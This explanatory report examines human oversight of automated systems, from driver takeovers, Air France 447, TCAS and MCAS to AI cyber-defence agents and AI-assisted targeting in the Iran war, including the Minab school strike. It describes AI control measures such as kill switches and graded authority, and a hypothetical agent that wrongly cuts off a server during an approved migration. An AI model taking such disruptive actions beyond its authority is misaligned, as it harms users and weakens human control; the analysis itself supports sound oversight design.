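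They also warn that collisions depend on the slowest drivers, not the average ones. In conditions where drivers took longer on average, their times also tended to vary more (the correlation was 0.82). The averages leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less need to hurry because nobody can get hurt.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives figures from an experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which young drivers who were talking on the phone in heavy traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. Takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, as a lognormal distribution does. If these times were lognormal, about 13% of drivers would take more than 5 seconds and about 2% would take more than 7. Even a driver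 who took over in 4.9 seconds would have only 0.1 seconds of a 5-second budget left to avoid the hazard.

### Touching the controls and driving well

Drivers can have both hands on the wheel before they know what to do, so Liang and colleagues count a driver as having taken over only from the first deliberate input. Researchers usually define this as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. Drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet ready in different situations, probably because the movement is largely a reflex, but the time they take to make a deliberate input varies much more.

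Even a deliberate input doesn't mean that the driver is in full control. In an experiment by Wu, Yao, Deng and Yuan (2024), included in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds before the automation reached its limit. They took over in 2.1 to 3.5 seconds on average, but the researchers recommended allowing 15 seconds. Other studies in the review recommended times ranging from 5 seconds upwards. Experiments often use 7 seconds, but one of the earliest studies to test that interval found that drivers still had poor awareness of the situation.

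Liang and colleagues define the takeover buffer as the time left after the driver's first input. They suggest that it should be small and positive, partly because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. But in the experiment with the 15-second budget, the buffer was about 12 seconds. A small buffer may be long enough to straighten a car on an empty road but far too short to find a gap in traffic, so designers can't set the buffer from takeover times alone.

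Recent recordings from real roads also show that the danger often continues after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from driver assistance by 364 drivers. They examined 6,206 in which the driver was following the lane or another car and had not taken over to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to intervene before the assistance switched off, so measuring their response from the switch-off would miss the start of most of these interventions.

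In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

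This does not mean the drivers made things worse. If a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres a second, the time to collision is 5 seconds. After another 1.2 seconds at the same closing speed, the time to collision is 3.8 seconds, whether a person or a machine is driving. Drivers often take over because a gap is shrinking, and braking takes time to reverse that. The recordings cannot show what the assistance would have done if the driver had not taken over. Many came from enthusiasts who had volunteered and installed an open-source driving system, and they may handle takeovers better than most drivers. Still, the most dangerous moment often comes after the driver touches the brake, so a test that ends there would miss it.

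### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot was a conventional control system, not a learned model, but the two copilots had to take over from it without warning while the captain was resting. The final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, is detailed enough to reconstruct the events almost second by second.

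| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot flying announced that he had the controls |
| 11 | The other pilot said that they had lost the speed readings |
| 31 | The speed on the left-hand display became correct again |
| 46 | The stall warning began to sound continuously |
| 97 | The captain returned to the cockpit |
| 263 | The aircraft hit the sea |

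Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The crew mainly needed to hold a suitable pitch and thrust until the readings came back. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Recovery from a stall requires lowering the nose, but he mostly kept it raised.

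By the measure used in the driving experiments, this takeover was very fast. The pilot flying noticed the disconnection and acted almost at once, but neither copilot ever understood what was happening. His first actions also shortened the time available by turning a temporary loss of speed readings into a stall, so a time budget calculated at disconnection would have been wrong a few seconds later. The other pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The BEA judged these instructions imprecise but sufficient for managing the situation in the short term, and found that the pilot flying did not correct the climb enough.

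The cockpit gave the pilots confusing information. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Guidance bars reappeared on the displays and showed a command to raise the nose. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the system rejected the readings the warning depended on. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to bring the problem back.

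The captain had almost 11,000 flying hours, but he had not seen how the situation developed and could not work it out from the instruments and what the copilots told him. The accident is therefore strong evidence that experience can't replace situation awareness. It is weaker evidence of skill decay, because the copilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings and may have lacked the skill from the start. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed, and had often doubted stall warnings.

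### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery fired to defend itself. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, contributed to the accident.

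The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, according to a summary of the inquiry from Britain's Ministry of Defence. That is much longer than the few seconds drivers need to take over, but the crew had few ways to check the target in that time. The Tornado's identification equipment wasn't working, and the army's briefing later called for better direct communication between air-defence controllers and aircraft. Waiting may have been the most useful check, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew might have been killed while they waited.

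Formally, the crew had to approve firing, so doing nothing would have spared the aircraft. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew trained this way treats firing as the default and needs a reason to stop, so its role is closer to vetoing a shot than approving one. The crew must use that veto within the minute it has to decide, and it may have no independent evidence for doing so.

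The summary also criticises the rules for classifying missiles as too broad for the known threat from Iraq. Broad rules are dangerous when threats are rare because most alarms can then be false, as most cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen were. If a system tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft for every real anti-radiation missile and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the aircraft, it will produce about ten false identifications for each true one.

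A second battery shot down an American fighter in the same war, and the two shootdowns killed three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriots also seem to have intercepted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and that a Pentagon advisory panel considered the system a "substantial success". But success against ballistic missiles is weak evidence of how well the system could recognise aircraft. The panel found that the cause of the shootdowns was "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

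According to SpaceNews, the panel also concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. A larger part would help only if operators also had better information or different training. If they see the same classification and still expect it to be right, asking them to confirm it adds a step that does not test whether it is correct.

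### Can training and better displays solve the problem?

Some of these failures look fixable. The BEA recommended regular practice in recovering from stalls, including at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider a display of the angle at which the wings meet the air. Both would help with a failure investigators now understand well. Practice also had one of the largest effects in the driving studies, where drivers took over a second faster the second time. But the second takeover came in the same experiment, when drivers knew what might happen. A driver who has to take over once every two years may respond more like someone doing it for the first time.

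Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some might welcome it, since she knew of a plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Where that would be too risky, she recommended simulators, which can make a few of the operators' responses automatic enough to give them time to think. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Training for such faults has to teach general ways of solving problems, and she thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to handle situations the instructions don't cover.

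*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigates whether people can learn teamwork skills efficiently and so work better with an AI agent. Earlier results on a related kind of training are mixed. In two pilot studies, Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, found that early guidance in how to use an AI partner led to more robust teamwork than self-paced learning, but did not improve results on a design task. Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, found that guided training also led to more robust teamwork on a logistics task, where the guided teams tended to score higher as well.

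These experiments taught people to use an AI partner while learning a new task. A supervisor also has to know when to stop relying on one, possibly months after training and after thousands of cases that the machine got right. To test that, researchers could train people, let them supervise a reliable system for several months, and then introduce a failure that the training had not covered. Comparing them with an untrained group would show how much of the benefit had lasted.

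Adding training, procedures and displays can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue this in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, which applies Bainbridge's idea to these remedies. A new alarm, for example, might help in a quiet control room but would have added to the noise in the cockpit of Air France 447. Operators can also come to depend on a good display that then fails in an emergency.

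Training and displays can shorten the four steps of an intervention, but they can't make a person fast enough for every window. In the ambulance example, even a call-taker who is already watching the screen needs 10 seconds, so an 8-second window would make the veto useless. The designer then has to find more time or stop relying on the supervisor. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors to give drivers earlier warning. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she concluded that only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

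## Authority given to the machine in advance

Under advance delegation, people decide before a crisis which actions a machine may take alone, on what evidence, and within what limits, as the medical director did in the ambulance example. This lets them apply their judgement even when a danger develops faster than anyone can respond.

The argument for delegating a decision to a machine has four premises: no person could respond in time, people can specify the situation in advance, the action is limited or reversible, and the sensing is reliable. An automatic shutdown for the overheating pump described earlier would satisfy all four if the pump seized in 5 seconds instead of 90, always passed a known temperature before seizing, could restart within minutes, and had a reliable thermometer. If the thermometer often stuck at a high reading, the plant would repeatedly lose production for no reason,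 even though the other three premises still held.

### Collision avoidance in airliners

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which sends signals to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate whether a collision is likely. It first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to be ready. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, usually a command to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

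Regulators have delegated the choice of manoeuvre to TCAS and left the flying to the pilots because of the time available. Pilots train to start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, which is long enough for a person to respond but too short for two crews to work out who should climb.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, as well as an Airbus at a second workstation, while his colleague rested. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

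| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews received a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issued "descend" in the Boeing and "climb" in the Tupolev |
| 33 | A pilot in the Tupolev pointed out the command to climb, and the instructor in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction |
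| 13 | The Boeing crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller didn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS issued "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. With TCAS, the Boeing would have descended and the Tupolev climbed. With only the controller's instructions, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev, which had lost about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, would have passed below it. Instead, the Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

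The rules of the time did not clearly forbid what the Tupolev crew did. International procedures described TCAS as an aid and let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout above TCAS, while a European training leaflet said pilots should follow TCAS if it disagreed with the controller. The controller could not see the TCAS commands, and he told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

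A team therefore has to decide before an emergency whether the person or the machine takes precedence. The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds to act after the command to climb, and used some of them to discuss whom to obey. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its procedures to require crews to follow resolution advisories even when a controller contradicts them (Flight Safety Foundation, 2004). ICAO also gave stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings precedence over TCAS, and let pilots refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft.

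TCAS takes precedence partly because its data are more current than the controller's radar, according to FlightGlobal. It also coordinates the commands to the two aircraft, so a pilot who ignores one command undermines the other. In one incident, described in a bulletin on the site of DHMI, Turkey's airports authority, a controller had told a Boeing to climb, but TCAS commanded it to descend. The crews of the Boeing and an Airbus both followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. Learmount describes another incident, in which a controller told a Boeing 767 to climb just before TCAS commanded it to descend. The 767 climbed, as did the Airbus approaching it, and they passed 400 feet apart. Two incidents can't show how many collisions the rule prevents, but they fit the reasoning behind it.

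### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts a fighter's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, the system prompts the pilot to avoid it. If the pilot does nothing, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

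An F-16 student lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "recover" over the radio, but the student couldn't respond. Auto GCAS, which didn't need the pilot to respond, pulled the jet up less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

The designers gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low or dive at the ground on purpose. A system that kept interrupting them would itself be dangerous, and pilots might switch it off. The F-16's earlier system only sounded warnings, and a former pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that it gave some nuisance alarms.

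Auto GCAS avoids most needless interventions by waiting until the last instant at which it can still recover the aircraft. Suppose the pilot is unconscious in one of every 1,000 steep dives. Ten seconds before the last instant, all 1,000 dives look alike, and a system that intervened then would be wrong 999 times. By the last instant, perhaps 997 pilots have pulled up by themselves, so the system intervenes in three dives and is wrong in two. Only a machine that reacts almost instantly can wait this long and still recover the aircraft.

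Tests on 103 flights included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. This is good evidence of reliability, though it is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, though some of those pilots might have survived without it. Popular Science reports two cases in which unconscious pilots woke during the recovery and helped to complete it. The count of saves also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, the case for delegation is strong here because the action is brief, the pilot can override it, and the terrain map is accurate.

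### One faulty sensor

Boeing gave its 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically if a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a misaligned sensor gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Arkansas Online (2019) reports that investigators blamed similar problems for an Ethiopian Airlines crash the following March, which killed 157.

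Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including poor maintenance and training, so MCAS was not the only cause. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that one factor was MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing, in line with official guidance, had assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, and that the Lion Air pilots took longer. They also didn't understand what was happening. According to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS.

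The design thus relied on pilots to correct false activations of a system they had never heard of. Even a pilot who took over within three seconds would have had to do so repeatedly. The value of a rule of precedence depends on the quality of the evidence on which the machine acts. The Tupolev crew at Überlingen should have followed the machine's instruction, but deferring to the machine on the 737 MAX would have been fatal.

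That evidence has to be especially good when the danger is rare. Suppose the nose rises too far on one flight in a million, and a sensor gives a false warning on one flight in 100,000. A system that relies on one sensor will then activate wrongly about ten times for each correct activation. If it needs two sensors to agree and they fail independently, false activations fall to one flight in 10 billion, and it will activate correctly about 10,000 times for each mistake. World of Aviation reports that Boeing redesigned MCAS after the crashes to compare both of the aircraft's sensors. Two sensors help much less if one cause can disable both, as ice probably did to the speed probes on Air France 447. When two sensors disagree, the system can't identify the correct one, so it has to stop and leave the pilots without its help.

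### Delegating to a learned model

TCAS, Auto GCAS and MCAS all follow rules that engineers wrote. Engineers can work out from an aircraft's path and the terrain when Auto GCAS will act. They can't work out in the same way when a model that has learned from examples to recognise a cyberattack will act, and they often have no exact description of an attack to check the model against.

*SecODD* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI agent notices a server renaming files in bulk. This is a common sign of ransomware, software that encrypts files so that an attacker can demand payment. The evidence is accurate, but the agent doesn't know that the renaming is part of an approved data migration, so it cuts the server off from the network and customers lose a service they were using.

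People can still limit what a learned model may do, even if they can't specify what it will conclude. *SecODD* borrows an idea from self-driving cars, which is to declare the conditions under which automation may act. In its example, the organisation would require two independent signs of ransomware before the agent could isolate a server. It would reduce the agent's authority whenever information about planned changes was missing, and suspend it after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical equipment.

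Cyber defence also faces opponents who, unlike the terrain Auto GCAS avoids, can study the defence and change their methods. Hackers might disguise an attack as routine maintenance, or fake an attack so that the defender's own system shuts down something important. Hackers gain more from the second trick when the model is allowed to take more disruptive actions without human approval.

### What automatic cyber defence has achieved

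Cyber defenders can have very little time to respond. Microsoft reports that attackers can now encrypt thousands of devices in less than five minutes. The company, which sells an automatic defence, states that it works with over 99% confidence and disrupts ransomware in three minutes on average. Neither figure measures how often the system cuts off legitimate users.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured the gains and losses from giving a machine authority in advance, using a simulation with 73 attack cases over two days. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, a language model isolated the suspected computer or account if it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts it classified as harmless, and sent the rest to a person.

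| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain them | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic containment actions a day | None | 16, of which 2 were wrongful |

The model acted faster but contained barely half as many attacks. The policy let it both isolate suspects and dismiss alerts, and much of the shortfall came from dismissing alerts about real attacks. Assuming each alert had one outcome, the model dismissed about 54 a day. If the model could only isolate suspects and people reviewed everything else, they would have about 60 reviews a day. This arrangement might contain more attacks than either policy, but the simulation did not test it. The faster policy's median of 8.9 minutes would still be too slow for an attack that takes five. The two policies' medians also cover different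 sets of attacks, so automation may have saved less time on any given attack than the difference between the medians.

Raising the required confidence to 95% cut automatic actions from 16 to 14 a day and wrongful ones from 2 to 1.3. About 1.3 of the two actions it prevented each day would have been correct, so a higher threshold alone was a poor way to avoid mistakes.

Small error rates can also add up when a system runs continuously. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested automatic disconnection on a network of connected devices. The system detected all 24 simulated attacks, but during 137 minutes of normal activity it wrongly flagged four of its one-minute checks (2.92%). At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 42 checks a day, although several might belong to one episode. A home could probably tolerate a few brief disconnections, but a hospital with networked infusion pumps could not.

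### What the US Army lets its agents do

US Army Cyber Command is using AI agents on its networks, but its head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that all of the agents' work still had a "human-in-the-loop". *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that staff watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents begin in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. People then retrain them, let them into the real network, and gradually loosen the restrictions.

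Eubank said that none of the agents had "strayed" so far. That is reassuring about agents under close supervision, but it can't show what they would do without supervision. It is also unclear how quickly people could intervene. Ceder reports that the agents' teams check in with the human team daily, which may suit data analysis but would be far too slow to stop a wrongful disconnection.

A separate army pilot, Project Griffin, is meant to respond to attacks faster than people can. In its request to companies, the army asked for a system that would automatically isolate computers and block malicious traffic, and record every action. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, administrators must also be able to adjust the confidence needed for each level of response, stop pending actions within seconds with a "master kill switch", and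 undo the system's commands. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in October for the $2.6 million pilot. The capabilities described here are design requirements, and the army has not published results. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the army also wants autonomous agents for attacking adversaries' networks. The ability to undo commands may be of little use in those attacks.

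### Graded limits

An organisation doesn't have to give a machine full authority or none. It can start with actions that do little harm and are easy to reverse. A hospital might set limits like these for its own network:

| Action | Machine's authority | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address | Acts at once | Block expires after 30 minutes |
| Isolate one office laptop | Acts on two independent signs of attack | At most 10 an hour, each for 30 minutes |
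| Disable an administrator's account | Asks a person, and acts if nobody answers within 2 minutes | A person reviews it the same day |
| Disconnect the patient-records server | Only recommends | A person must approve |

The machine can act on weaker evidence if its actions expire automatically. Suppose isolating a laptop during a real attack prevents a loss of 500 units, and wrongly isolating one loses 1 unit a minute. If staff take four hours to notice a mistake, the loss is 240 units, and the machine should act only when the chance of an attack exceeds 240/(240 + 500), or 32%. If the isolation expires after 30 minutes, a mistake loses 30 units and the threshold falls to about 6%. But an attacker could wait half an hour, so the machine must be able to renew the isolation if signs of an attack remain.

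Reversing a command doesn't always reverse its effects. Reconnecting the records server takes a moment, but a doctor may already have prescribed a drug without seeing the patient's allergies. Project Griffin's planned functions range from setting temporary firewall blocks to patching software, and a faulty patch may be much harder to undo than a block.

A rate limit caps the damage from a mistake that repeats. If a faulty update made the model flag all 2,000 of the hospital's laptops, the system would isolate only 10 in the first hour, and staff would have time to notice. The same limit would be too low to contain ransomware that was spreading to hundreds of laptops a minute. The hospital could have the system call a person when it reached the limit, and let that person raise it, but then the response to the worst attacks would again depend on how quickly a person acts.

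Exceptions need limits too. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) found that about 90% of a defence system's false alarms came from staff travelling abroad, automated software deployment and after-hours maintenance. Registering trips, scoring the deployment tools separately and pre-approving maintenance for set periods cut the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 4.1%. But *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) shows that exceptions to detection rules tend to accumulate and persist. Of the exceptions it examined that named a file or its location, an attacker could satisfy 64.1% just by giving a malicious file the right name. An exception that expires when the maintenance ends gives an attacker much less time to use it.

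Reviews of the machine's actions should determine whether its authority grows or shrinks. They have to include a sample of the alerts it dismissed, since many of the attacks it failed to contain in the simulation were among them. A short record without errors is weak evidence that the machine is reliable. A model that is wrong in 10% of its actions still has about a 4% chance of getting 30 in a row right, and a board that wants to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1% needs to see about 300 correct actions in a row. The count should start again after a major update, because the model may behave differently.

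## Human approval of machine-made plans in war

Armed forces that use AI to plan strikes usually require a person to approve the target or method of attack the software proposes before anyone fires. How much protection this gives depends on what the approver can find out and change in the time available.

Meaningful human control means that a person has the time, information and power to change the outcome. Approval is nominal when the procedure requires a person's consent but that person lacks at least one of the three. Suppose a system identifies a warehouse as an arms depot and recommends bombing it. An officer with half an hour, last week's photographs and the authority to reject the target has meaningful control. The officer's approval is nominal if they have only 20 seconds, see only the words "arms depot", or would be punished for delaying the strike.

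The same act of approval can occur with or without real human control. Janes describes an automated strike, an example given by the software company Palantir, in which a pilot would only need to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. The pilot might exercise real control that way if they can see the target and have a minute to look, but not if they see only coordinates.

An army could test how carefully its officers review machine-made target lists by planting targets known to be wrong in an exercise and counting how many the officers catch. This would be a better test than counting refusals, because an officer who approves 200 targets in a row may be carefully checking a good list.

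The definition is hardest to apply when an officer has plenty of time and full authority, but the only evidence available is the database the machine used to make its recommendation. If the database is wrong, the officer can study the entry for hours and still approve the strike, because time gives the officer control only if they can use it to get independent evidence.

### The argument for speed

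The military argument for machine planning has three premises: the side that acts faster gains an advantage, the machine's plans are good enough, and people can check them in the time saved.

The first premise is easiest to accept for targets that move. If a missile launcher will drive away in 15 minutes, people who need 19 minutes to plan a strike will miss it. If a machine plans the strike in one minute, people have 14 minutes left to check the plan and carry it out. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the 2026 war with Iran, said that AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that officials valued the speed because it kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost.

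Because buildings don't move, the attacker's own plan usually sets the deadline for striking them. Hitting many sites at once has military value because it gives the enemy no time to disperse. But planners can check fixed sites in the weeks before the first strike, when spending an extra hour on each one doesn't sacrifice surprise.

Striking faster is also different from winning. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the two. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in late November. A slower campaign might have gone worse, so this doesn't refute the first premise, but it does limit how much risk to civilians the promise of speed can justify.

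### The DASH experiments

The best-known evidence for the other two premises comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of simulated battles held in Las Vegas in 2025. In DASH 2, people and AI tools had to choose weapons for targets that had already been identified. In DASH 3, they had to make fuller plans, such as for carrying out an airstrike or protecting a drifting navy ship.

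| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all viable |
| DASH 3, time taken | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH 3, plans judged viable | 48% | 97% for the best system |

In DASH 2, people took more than five minutes per plan, while the software took less than a second. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, although a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take almost 17 hours, so in practice a commander would see only the few that the software ranked highest.

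The DASH 3 result looks much stronger, but the Air Force both ran the programme and judged the plans. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the service's own account, does not name the judges or mention whether they knew which plans came from machines. Col. John Ohlund, who led the work, described the machines as "up to 90% faster", but a drop from 19 minutes to under one is about 95%, so the published figures may come from different comparisons.

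The 97% figure is for the best of several systems, while the 48% figure is for people in general. Picking the best performer after a test overstates its accuracy. If six tools were each right 90% of the time and each submitted 30 plans, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one scored 97% or better by luck. The Air Force could reasonably buy the best tool, but it would need a fresh test to measure that tool's accuracy, and a fair comparison would be with the best human planners.

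The human planners also worked under conditions that probably lowered their score. Ohlund explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their usual training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the human planners often forgot or misremembered under pressure.

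The company behind the best tool had meanwhile reorganised all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The "under a minute" figure excludes that work, and in a war somebody would have to redo some of it whenever the guidance or the data changed. Still, wars produce unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and the experiment is fair evidence that software handles both better than a tired planner. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing such plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that forces can carry out.

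Neither account gives a time for checking the machine's plans, so the experiments do not test the third premise. If each check takes 5 minutes, a commander who wants one plan gets it in 6 minutes instead of 19, but waits 51 minutes if one person has to check all ten.

It is also unclear how well the people in DASH 3 could have checked plans that were usually better than their own. If a reviewer approved 80% of viable plans and stopped 60% of the others, they would reject about 21 of every 100 plans from the best system, and only about 2 of those would deserve it. Even so, the share of bad plans would fall from 3% before review to 1.5% among those approved. When the machine offers ten alternatives, that reduction is worth losing a fifth of the good plans.

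"Viable" also has a narrow meaning here. The tools worked out routes, fuel, timing and which forces to send, so a plan could pass on all of these and still target the wrong building.

### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States used AI planning on a large scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications in one display. Klare reports that it can list and rank targets, pick the unit best placed to strike, and propose a route and weapons. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

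Older figures give some reason for caution about how accurately Maven identifies objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. It has probably improved since. The war's most notorious error occurred in establishing what a building was used for, which is a different task from recognising a vehicle in a picture.

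On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An early report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a toll of at least 175. The school had its own website and stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter. The wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times.

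These facts are well established, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings on why the strike happened, although members of Congress had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) presents outdated intelligence and reliance on AI as findings of the Pentagon's investigation, but the public knows of them only through people who spoke to journalists.

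The fullest such account is an investigation by Bloomberg, which EconoTimes summarises. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and that Maven then recommended it as one of the first day's targets. They also said some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes, and no specialist in civilian harm assessed the site.

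Other reports describe missed chances to correct the record. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was in a system not connected to the main one, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said senior officers bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

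People disagree about whether AI contributed at all. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the analysts who compile target lists over many years. They said people had selected the compound as a target well in advance, and reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. *The New York Times* also reported in March that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

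Palantir denies that its software was at fault. The company said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's retelling of the Bloomberg investigation. Palantir also told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

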